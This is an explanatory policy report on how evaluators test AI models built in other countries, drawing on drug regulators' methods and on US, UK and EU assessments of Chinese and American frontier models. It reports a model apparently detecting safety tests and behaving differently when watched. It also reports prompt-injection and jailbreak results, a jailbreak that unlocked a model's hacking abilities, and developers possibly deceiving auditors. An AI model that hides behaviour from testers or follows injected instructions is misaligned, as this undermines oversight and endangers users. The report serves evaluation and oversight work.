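# Evaluating AI models developed in other countries: what drug regulation suggests

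## The problem, and how drug regulators reach firms abroad

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides which medicines can be sold in the United States, can order a testing laboratory in New Jersey to open its records and can go to court if the owner refuses. It can only ask a laboratory in Hyderabad to do the same, and its inspectors can visit a foreign site only if the firm agrees.

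People who evaluate artificial intelligence are often in the same position as that inspector. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time, and a handful of companies, mostly American and Chinese, build nearly all of them. An evaluator is a body independent of the developer that tests a model or checks what the developer says about it. An evaluator in London may need to know whether a model from California or Hangzhou could help someone break into a hospital's computers. The developer's home state, meaning the country whose law binds it, could pass a law to force an answer, but the evaluator cannot compel the developer to hand over documents or admit inspectors, and cannot fine the developer for misleading it.

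Drug regulators have dealt with this problem for decades because so many medicines are made abroad. Their methods are the obvious place to look for ideas, though some depend on features of the drug trade that AI lacks.

### Market access as leverage

The FDA cannot command a foreign manufacturer, but it can attach conditions to permission to sell to Americans. The firm must file its evidence and open its plant to inspectors. Since 2012, US law has treated a medicine as adulterated, and so unfit for sale, if the factory's owner delays, denies or limits an inspection. A firm can refuse these conditions and sell elsewhere, but few want to because the American market is so large.

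Much of the FDA's inspection work depends on this kind of consent. *Drug Safety* (2024), a review by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, reports 621 foreign inspections and 444 domestic ones in fiscal year 2023.

The threat of blocking sales works only on firms that want to sell in the country concerned, so a small market has less leverage than a large one. The regulator must also be willing to go without the product, which is hard when patients need the drug and nobody else makes it. Both limits matter for AI. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to restrict a model's access to the EU market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But a government that wants to examine a model because its own defenders need it is in a poor position to threaten a ban, and the EU still waited months for access to Anthropic's most powerful model (Euronews,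 2026, *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later*).

### Four practices

Regulators turn this leverage into knowledge about foreign products in four main ways.

Most of the work is dossier review, in which the firm submits a structured file of trial results and chemistry and manufacturing data. The regulator's reviewers look for gaps and contradictions, send questions back, and withhold approval until the answers satisfy them. Because everything in the file comes from the firm, review alone is better at catching weak evidence than invented evidence.

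Foreign inspections give regulators some of the information that the file cannot. Inspectors travel to the plant and check whether it follows good manufacturing practice (GMP), the rules on how firms must make, control and record medicines. This requires a large staff. GAO found that vacancies among the FDA's drug investigators rose from 9% in November 2021 to 16% in June 2024, that investigators can spend up to 75% of their time travelling, and that total inspections in 2023 were 36% below the 2019 level. Unannounced visits abroad were still a pilot programme in May 2024.

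Mutual recognition spares regulators some inspection trips abroad. Two authorities agree to accept each other's inspections in place of their own, once each is satisfied that the other inspects properly. Reliance is looser and one-way. An authority uses another's assessment but makes its own decision, and the other authority doesn't promise to do the same. The FDA used foreign regulators' reports more widely when the pandemic stopped travel, and has kept using them since.

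The fourth practice, data-integrity enforcement, deals with lying. Data integrity means that records are complete, original, unaltered and attributable to a named person. Inspectors look for deleted test runs, backdated entries and results copied from one batch to another. If they find any, the regulator can reject the firm's data or bar its products from the market. The regulator doesn't need a foreign court to do this, so it can penalize foreign firms that a prosecutor in its own country could not reach.

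### What there is to verify about a model

Drug inspectors have a fairly settled list of things to check. The list for AI models is less settled, but four kinds of claim come up repeatedly.

An evaluator may want to know about the model's capabilities, for example whether it can write working attack code or guide a novice through a dangerous synthesis. The evaluator may also want to know about its safeguards, which are the training that makes it refuse harmful requests and the classifiers (separate programs that screen its inputs and outputs). Both are properties of a system that an evaluator can test.

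The developer's conduct is a different matter. It includes what data the company used for training, whether it followed its own release rules, and whether it left unfavourable results out of its report. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) adds a less obvious item, the company's judgements about what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing. These judgements shape the safety claim, but no rule obliges developers to disclose them as decisions, and questioning the model will not reveal them.

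Last, the evaluator needs to know that the tested model is the deployed one. Pills tested in a laboratory come from more or less the same sealed batch as those sold in a pharmacy, but a company can change a model on its servers, and everything around it, overnight. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that a new tool, a looser filter or a change in which model handles which request can alter the risk even when the model itself stays the same. They call this configuration drift.

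### Open and closed models, and how far an evaluator can see

How much of this an outsider can check depends first on how the developer releases the model. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download and run its weights, which are the numbers set during training that determine its behaviour. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own computers, and outsiders send questions through its service.

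*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access to a closed model. Black-box access lets the evaluator question the model and read its outputs, sometimes including its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, and may let the evaluator fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples). White-box access gives the evaluator full access, including the activations (the values passing through the network as it works), the gradients (which show how changing each weight would change the result), and fine-tuning towards any objective the evaluator chooses.

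The differences matter because an evaluator who can only question a model may miss things. There are far too many possible inputs to cover by sampling, and black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that switch on a different behaviour. An evaluator who can fine-tune the model may bring out an ability that refusal training had hidden. Developers, though, worry that deeper access will leak sensitive information. Even next-word probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and architecture, and a leaked list of safeguard weaknesses would help attackers. Charnock and colleagues think that technical and legal safeguards can contain most of these risks, for instance by letting evaluators run deep tests through an interface without moving the weights.

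Evaluators can get white-box access to an open-weight model without asking anyone, which makes American and British tests of Chinese models possible. But the download doesn't reveal the developer's conduct or prove that the company's own chat service runs the same weights. Publishing the weights also weakens the leverage described above. A customs officer can hold a shipment of tablets, but once a model's weights are published, copies are widely available, and a ban affects hardly anyone except firms that openly sell services built on the model. The best models are mostly closed, though the gap is not wide. The UK's AI Security Institute found that, on cyber tasks, two recent Chinese open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier.

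### Access levels and assurance levels

Two schemes from January 2026 try to turn these distinctions into a common scale. One grades what the developer gives the evaluator, and the other grades how much the result should be trusted.

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, which combine depth of access with background information and time:

- **AL1** is black-box access with minimal information. The evaluator can also try versions of the model without refusal training and switch the classifiers off.
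- **AL2** is grey-box access with substantial information. It adds fine-tuning, next-word probabilities, the classifiers' responses and a detailed account of how the company ran its own tests.
- **AL3** is white-box access with comprehensive information, including the company's full internal test reports and a breakdown of the training data.

The first two levels allow at least 20 business days, the period that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats as appropriate for most evaluations. AL3 allows longer. In practice, evaluators have had much less time. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025, had about a week or less. Charnock and colleagues judge AL2 "clearly within reach" for frontier companies today, but they note that no outside evaluator had yet piloted AL3's white-box access on a closed model.

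Brundage and colleagues start by asking what could still be wrong with an audit's conclusion. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) apply to a whole company as well as to single models.

| Level | What the auditor gets | What can still escape the auditor | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access, some internal documents, the company's written statements | Any intentional concealment; undisclosed systems or training runs | Achievable now, with early pilots complete |
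| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, samples of logs, records of computing use, interviews across the company | Sophisticated fraud; problems outside the sample | Early to mid-2026, given investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models and authority to examine anything | Collusion, or tampering with the monitoring itself | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks, unannounced visits, signed statements from chips about the software they run | Methods of evasion that the designers never thought of | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

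So only AAL-1 counted as feasible at the time of writing. AAL-2 needed agreed methods and better protection for trade secrets, and the dates for the top two levels assumed that large investments would begin soon. Brundage and colleagues put the cost of an AAL-1 audit at very roughly $300,000 to $600,000, and of AAL-2 at $1 million or more. (The two schemes do not line up neatly. Brundage and colleagues allow some raw next-word scores at AAL-1, which Charnock and colleagues would class as grey-box.)

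The step from AAL-2 to AAL-3 matters most for a foreign evaluator. At AAL-2 and below, auditors assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. That assumption is tolerable for a domestic company, because lying to an auditor can lead to court action. It is much less safe when the developer answers to another state and may have that state's encouragement to deceive. Evaluators therefore need the upper levels more when the developer is foreign, though they are less likely to get them.

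### Who the evaluators are

The American body is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. It began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and in 2026 was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Most of its published model assessments use the CAISI name. It works through voluntary agreements with developers. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reported new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover testing before and after release. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

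That counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute, dates from November 2023. It has tested many frontier models before release, but it has no legal power to make a company share one. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) say that it relies on the goodwill of the leading developers and that its access has been under threat.

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the exception because its requests have legal force. Its staff is small for the job. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models has 36 people. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, is relevant because the newest models can find and exploit flaws in the software that European networks run on.

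Private evaluators do much of the remaining testing. METR and Apollo Research test models for dangerous abilities and deceptive behaviour, usually by arrangement with the developer. Others build tests for governments. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI produced with the American centre. Scale kept the questions private so that no developer could train a model on them.

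### Independent of whom?

All of these bodies call for trust on the ground that they are independent, and the word covers two separate requirements.

The familiar kind of independence is independence from the developer. An auditor whom the developer pays, or who hopes for more work, has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues want lead auditors to hold no shares in the company and auditing firms to avoid depending on a single client. They also note that making the fee independent of the result is not enough, since an auditor may still fear losing future access after a harsh report. Government bodies can have the same fear. The British institute takes no fees from developers, but if developers can withdraw its access at will, it risks losing that access by annoying them. A drug regulator is in a far stronger position, because the firm needs the regulator's approval more than the regulator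 needs the firm.

The other requirement is independence from the interests of the evaluator's own government. This matters far more when a state body judges a rival country's product, or vouches for its own country's, than when the FDA inspects a plant in Ohio. The American centre's mandate, published on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* page, includes evaluating "U.S. and adversary" systems and representing American interests abroad to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". According to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), one of the centre's focus areas is shaping the international environment to support the adoption of American AI. The centre is therefore responsible for both testing foreign models and promoting their American competitors.

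The centre has also moved closer to the White House. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report that relies on two unnamed former officials, the White House recently asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. Critics fear that political staff could soften or bury findings, while others think the connection might bring the centre more money and attention.

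An assessment can meet one requirement and miss the other. A US order of June 2026 set up a classified assessment of models' cyber abilities, in which the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) includes a proposal to use federally funded research centres as outside assessors, because they do not depend on developers' money. That would meet the requirement of independence from developers, but the centres depend on contracts with the US government, so a regulator in Brussels or Beijing would have no more reason than before to trust their findings about an American model.

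The American tests may still be accurate, even though the government body that ran them has an interest in the result. Sceptics abroad can rerun the tests if the model is open-weight and the centre has published its methods, but the centre has stopped publishing its research.

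## American and British tests of Chinese models

In September 2025 the American centre, then called CAISI, published test results for three models from DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company it had no power to inspect or fine. CAISI did not need DeepSeek's help because anyone could download the weights. It ran the models locally instead of through DeepSeek's own service, as TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* noted.

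Drug regulators do much the same when they buy a medicine off the shelf and measure in a laboratory what the tablets contain. The manufacturer doesn't have to agree, or even know. Models are in one way easier to sample than medicines, which can vary from batch to batch, because all faithful copies of a set of weights are identical and one download can represent them all.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the procedure. Z.ai, the model's developer, is a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and ran them on its own cloud servers. It chose a compressed version because Z.ai itself seemed to serve that version to customers, and it followed Z.ai's recommended settings. It then reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check its set-up. These steps matter because a badly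 configured model scores low. When CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai supplies for mathematics, for example, the scores fell by 5–10%.

### The first tests: DeepSeek and Kimi K2 Thinking

CAISI compared DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.

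DeepSeek's models did worse on security. CAISI tested the models as agents, which can use tools such as email on a user's behalf, and planted malicious instructions in the material they handled. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents built on American frontier models. When CAISI used a common jailbreak (a way of wording a request to get round a model's refusals), R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

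In December 2025 CAISI reported on Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. It was the most capable Chinese model at its release, but its abilities were uneven. It scored 93.1% on one set of competition mathematics problems, slightly above GPT-5, but only 40% on a cyber benchmark where GPT-5 scored 73.5%. The censorship results depended heavily on language. The model's answers in Chinese agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, compared with 7% in English and very few in Spanish and Arabic. A tester who worked only in English would have missed most of this effect, so even evaluators with full access to a model can miss behavior they don't test for.

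### How CAISI arrived at "eight months behind"

By May 2026 CAISI was summing up its results in a single figure, estimating that DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed the American frontier by about eight months (CAISI, 2026). The method comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams where both the students' ability and the questions' difficulty are unknown.

CAISI treats each model as a student and each task as a question. Model *i* has an ability θᵢ, task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

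p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

If a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, its chance of solving the task is one half, and the chance rises towards certainty as ability exceeds difficulty. CAISI has a large grid of results showing which models solved which tasks, and a computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the grid. Because the difficulties are estimated too, a model that passes hard tasks gets more credit than one that passes easy tasks. CAISI can also use the method to estimate a model's benchmark score from a subset of the tasks, as it did for V4 Pro on the cyber benchmark CTF-Archive-Diamond.

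CAISI then puts the abilities on a scale like the one used for chess ratings, where 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 ± 28 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 ± 28. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI got the eight-month figure by matching V4 Pro to an earlier American model at its level, GPT-5, which had come out about eight months before.

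V4 Pro's results were uneven, as Kimi K2 Thinking's were, and a single number doesn't show this. V4 Pro was within three points of GPT-5.5 on all three mathematics benchmarks, but it scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on PortBench, a test of rewriting programs in another language. CAISI gives each of its five subject areas equal weight, and a different choice of subjects would produce a different lag. The ± 28 doesn't include the uncertainty from that choice.

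DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI attributes much of the disagreement to the choice of benchmarks. Two of the benchmarks it used, PortBench and part of a set of abstract puzzles, were not public, so developers could not have trained on the questions. But this also means outsiders cannot check whether the tasks are fair or the scoring is right. CAISI built PortBench itself and had not released a full description of it when it published the V4 Pro results. DeepSeek, or a sceptical government, has to trust the result even though CAISI's job includes promoting American AI.

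CAISI's partial answer is that it committed to the suite in advance, so it could not pick the benchmarks on which DeepSeek did badly. V4 Pro also did badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a public benchmark, though CAISI estimated part of that score.

The cost comparison is weaker. In 2025 CAISI reported that an American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. In 2026 it found V4 Pro cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with differences ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. Each comparison used one American model. In 2026 CAISI excluded American models that performed much worse or cost much more per token (the chunks of text by which companies bill), which left only GPT-5.4 mini. It counted only tasks that both models solved, and it left out both non-public benchmarks for technical reasons. It also used the developers' list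 prices, although a business can run V4 Pro on its own hardware at quite a different cost.

### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

Moonshot launched its next large model, Kimi K3, on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July and updated it on 12 August. They therefore tested the model before its weights were public. Moonshot later released the weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

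K3 had no public download, so the institutes presumably tested a hosted version. They said only that the "specifics" of the hosting setup had led them to run a selective set of cyber tests. One possible reason is that sending private test questions to a developer's server reveals them to the developer. K3's overall cyber rating was based on one benchmark of 41 tasks, and the institutes warned that its margin of error was wider than for other models.

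That benchmark, Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench, measures how far a model gets towards a working attack on each of 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The score is the share of milestones reached. The last milestone is running the attacker's own code on the target, which amounts to taking it over. The second test was a simulated company network called The Last Ones, with about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the American average on ExploitBench was 76.2% and that the older GLM-5.2 never reached the last milestone either.

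| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% on average |
| Tasks on which the model took over the target | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Steps reached in the simulated network, on average | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete attacks on the network | 1 in 10 attempts | not given | 6 and 7 in 10 for the two best |

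Two weeks before the joint assessment, CAISI had given GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench, with a standard error of 0.9 points. The joint assessment gave the same model 24%. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference, so some detail of the testing had probably changed, and differences of two or three points between CAISI's publications mean little. K3's eight-point lead over GLM-5.2 is large enough to take seriously, since both scores come from the same assessment. Its 44-point deficit to the American models is not in doubt. However, all 41 flaws are in one piece of software, V8, and a model that does poorly on it might do better on other software.

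The network results are less precise, and the institutes gave the average number of steps without a margin of error. One success in ten attempts proves that K3 can complete the attack, but its true success rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. The simulated network also had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this.

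### Why the American models ran without safeguards

The institutes tested the American closed models in the comparison with their system-level safeguards, the filters around the model, switched off. Ordinary customers can't do this, so the American developers must have given the institutes special access. Chinese developers didn't need to do so for their downloadable models.

The tests of American models depend on the goodwill of the companies that make them. If Anthropic or OpenAI stopped giving the institutes access to models without filters, the institutes would be measuring the filters along with the model. American scores would fall, and Chinese models would seem to have caught up.

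With the access in place, the test compares underlying ability reasonably well, since K3's safeguards didn't interfere either. It is a poor guide to which model would help a criminal most, because the public versions of the American models have their filters on. A criminal may get more from a model that scores 32% and answers the request than from one that scores 76% and blocks it.

CAISI handled this better in its GLM-5.2 report, where it measured ability and safeguards separately. For the safeguard tests, it left the filters on for the American models and ran the Chinese models without filters, as they would run if a user hosted them. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber questions, but it refused none of ten tasks that involved building an exploit step by step. CAISI cautioned that tests through the developers' own services might give different results. It also left the refusal training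 in place in every model, although users of open weights can remove it, so its safeguard results give a minimum for how easily someone could misuse GLM-5.2.

### What sampling cannot show

An assay shows what is in a tablet, but not whether the factory keeps honest records or what was in the batches the firm threw away. Similarly, tests of published weights can't show whether the developer keeps honest records or what the versions it discarded were like.

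K3's test results can't settle how Moonshot trained it. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused the company of distilling Anthropic's Fable, which means training K3 on Fable's answers. The Decoder points out that K3's results fit the charge. K3 does well on general benchmarks and badly on exploits, and Anthropic's filters block advanced requests about exploits, so Moonshot would have had few such answers to copy. But the results would look the same if Moonshot had put less effort into cyber skills. Settling the question would require training records, which only Moonshot can supply.

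Sampling also misses anything a developer does not release. On 14 August 2026 Z.ai announced that its new model, GLM-5.3, was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company would withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). An outsider who downloads the released weights can measure how well those controls work, but cannot tell what they changed or whether Z.ai still has a version without them.

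The largest gap is in what evaluators can learn about the developer's conduct. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models released by nine Chinese companies between 2021 and September 2026. Only 31 had a published safety result that the researchers could match to the model, and only nine had one by launch day. The companies may have run other tests in private, but an evaluator could not tell from the weights which companies had done so and which had done no testing.

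A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. Drug laboratories don't have this problem, because a tablet contains the same dose in the laboratory as in the patient. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the research group Neo Research found such detection in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. This casts more doubt on tests of refusals and honesty than on tests of skill. A model may refuse a request because it has detected the test, but if it builds a working exploit, it has the skill to do so whether or not it detected the test.

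Open weights should help here, because an evaluator can look inside the model for signs that it has recognised a test. CAISI's GLM-5.2 report scores only what the model wrote and did, so it doesn't use the one advantage that an open-weight model has over a closed model whose developer cooperates.

### Why a bad result cannot lead to a recall

Anybody can copy a model's published weights. This makes them easy to obtain for testing, but it also means that nobody can recall them the way a regulator can order the recall of a contaminated medicine.

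In January 2025, Italy blocked DeepSeek's app within 72 hours, but the weights remained free to download from Hugging Face and elsewhere, according to CEPS, a Brussels think tank (*Why we have six months to regulate the AI*, 2026). The EU's AI Act requires foreign developers entering the European market to appoint a representative there. CEPS observes that this achieves little when copies spread through sites that no representative controls.

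It is also hard to find out who is using a model. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on the CCP, compares Chinese models with the network equipment that Huawei and ZTE sold to American carriers. Congress had to set up a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment, but the equipment stayed where the carriers had installed it. A model is harder to trace, because a company can download it, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without saying where it came from. The committees estimate that removing the safeguards costs a few thousand dollars of computing. The developer cannot repair a flaw in copies that others already hold, and users do not have to switch if it publishes a better version.

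CEPS proposes putting legal duties on Hugging Face and similar sites, since most model downloads pass through them. This would probably be effective with businesses that want to obey the law, but less so with attackers, who can get the models elsewhere. The main sites are also American, so European regulators would again depend on firms based abroad.

The time to act is therefore before the weights come out. For K3 that period lasted eleven days, and the British and American results appeared four days before it ended. Neither government could make Moonshot wait, but they could use the tests to warn defenders about what attackers would soon have. If somebody tells defenders what is coming, they have as long to prepare as open-weight models take to catch up. On cyber tasks, UK AISI found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released in the first nine months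 of 2025.

### Political pressure on the American centre

When the first DeepSeek results came out in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and that the results showed why relying on foreign AI was dangerous. A reader abroad might conclude that the centre existed to produce such findings. A different complaint came from Congress a year later.

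On 13 August 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the CCP, wrote to Lutnick about the centre's troubles (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). Khanna wrote that Collin Burns lost his job as director in April after four days, and that many people blamed the administration's hostility to his former employer, Anthropic. He wrote that Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, though elsewhere in the letter he says that the White House ousted Fall too. Khanna also cited press reports that the centre had been blocked from publishing assessments of models, and that it had stopped publishing results on Chinese propaganda and censorship. He asked for explanations by 1 September. No reply from the Commerce Department has come to light.

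Khanna belongs to the opposition and relies largely on newspapers, but the centre's publications support the point about censorship. Its reports on DeepSeek in 2025 and on Kimi K2 Thinking included censorship results, but its 2026 reports on V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 did not. In its AI Action Plan, the administration had told the centre to do this work and to publish it "as appropriate". The claim about blocked reports is much harder to check because outsiders cannot examine unpublished reports.

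Dropping the censorship results is hard to explain as an attempt to make American AI look good, since those results embarrassed only the Chinese developers. Whatever the motive, the change makes the centre's output harder to interpret, because readers can allow for an evaluator that always favours its own side more easily than for one whose omissions change with its government's priorities.

The centre has published at least one assessment since the letter. On 17 September it called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, reports that finding. It also found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attacks but never worked against Claude. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so that comparison needs independent confirmation.

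Open weights allow other organisations to test a model too. Irregular, a private security firm, found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once, the best result it had seen from an open model, though still behind the leading models (AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026)). Japan's AI safety institute published its own tests on 30 October, which found the model more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code (日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026)). *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier. The British and American institutes had each judged Opus 4.6 the closest match in cyber ability to the earlier GLM-5.2, though the British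 institute found GLM-5.2 weaker on longer attacks.

This agreement is good evidence that the American cyber results are sound, regardless of what is happening to the centre's leadership. But it doesn't cover the results for the American models in the same charts. Japan's institute can download GLM-5.3 at any time, but to test GPT-5.5 or Mythos Preview with the filters off, it would have to ask their developers.

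## The European Union's wait for access to Claude Mythos

Claude Mythos is a closed model, so outsiders can test it only if its developer, Anthropic, agrees. EU officials began seeking access in the spring of 2026, and by September ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing a version of the model. In between, the US government cut off foreign users for 18 days. The EU also gained legal powers to demand access to models, though ENISA gained access to Mythos through negotiation.

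### Who could test Mythos in April

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April but did not release it to the public. According to *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, an analysis by the law firm CMS, Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic feared that a general release would make large-scale cyberattacks more likely, and it wanted defenders to repair important software before rival models caught up. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the preview to 12 American technology companies and about 40 other organisations.

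The UK's AI Security Institute also got access to the model. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

EU agencies had much less access to Claude Mythos. Politico spoke to eight national cyber agencies in Europe, and only Germany's said it had opened talks with Anthropic, but the company had not let it test the model (The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*). The EU AI Office was in contact with Anthropic under the EU's code of practice, which the company had signed, but the office would not say whether it had access.

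The Decoder attributes the difference to capacity. The British institute had £100 million of public money and more than 100 technical staff, and it had already tested at least 16 models. The AI Office had more than 125 staff, but rigid pay scales and months of internal procedure had made it hard to hire specialists. This explanation is plausible, but Anthropic was also free to choose its evaluators for any reason. A drug company that wants to sell in both Britain and the EU must satisfy both regulators, regardless of how capable it thinks their staff are.

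### Pressure in May and an offer in June

The European Parliament's internal market committee invited Anthropic to a hearing on 6 May, but Anthropic declined, citing short notice. That month 30 members from six political groups wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, and called for ENISA to get access (The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*).

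OpenAI took the opportunity to offer the Commission access to a new model that, like Mythos, could find and exploit security flaws. George Osborne, a former British chancellor who now works for the company, wrote to the Commission with the offer, according to LaCasse in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. At the hearing, Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, did not think the lack of access to Mythos was urgent. He said that companies were already patching their software successfully with less sophisticated models.

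Commission officials met Anthropic in San Francisco at the end of May, and by 1 June the company had agreed to let ENISA join Project Glasswing (Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026)). The Commission spoke only of "potential future access" because the terms were still open. The EU first had to set up its own security safeguards (Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*). The two sides also had to agree on how much of European systems Anthropic could see when European bodies used the model (heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*).

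If ENISA runs Mythos on the software of a European power company, the questions and answers will describe that company's weaknesses, and they may pass through an American firm's servers. Anthropic has its own reasons to keep such records. It holds customer data from Fable, its public version of Mythos, for 30 days to find and stop people who bypass the safeguards.

### What the US order of 12 June required

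In early June Anthropic released Mythos 5 to approved partners and Fable 5 to the public. They are the same model, but Fable 5 has more restrictions. On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 came out, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department.

The directive was an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a company privately that it needs an export licence for certain transactions. The department has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers (Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*). This letter was far broader, requiring Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person anywhere in the world access to the Mythos and Fable models, including its own foreign employees in the United States (Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export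 Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026)).

Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, though the letter didn't require it to disable them for Americans. The company said it could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice.

The department was apparently worried about a jailbreak that gave users of Fable 5 the hacking abilities of Mythos. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the letter contained no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. As the company understood it, the method amounted to asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, which other public models could do. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

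The department cited as legal grounds its power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. It applied the rule to foreigners of every nationality, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented. Mayer Brown notes that the department had previously held that remote use of cloud software was not an export. The department had published three opinions saying so, and Congress was considering a bill to give it the power it was now claiming. A Fable customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order.

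Even black-box testing is remote use, so if every query counts as an export, a foreign evaluator can test an American closed model only as long as the Commerce Department allows it. The order made no general exception for allied governments. The British institute had helped to test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but under the order's terms its foreign staff could no longer use the model.

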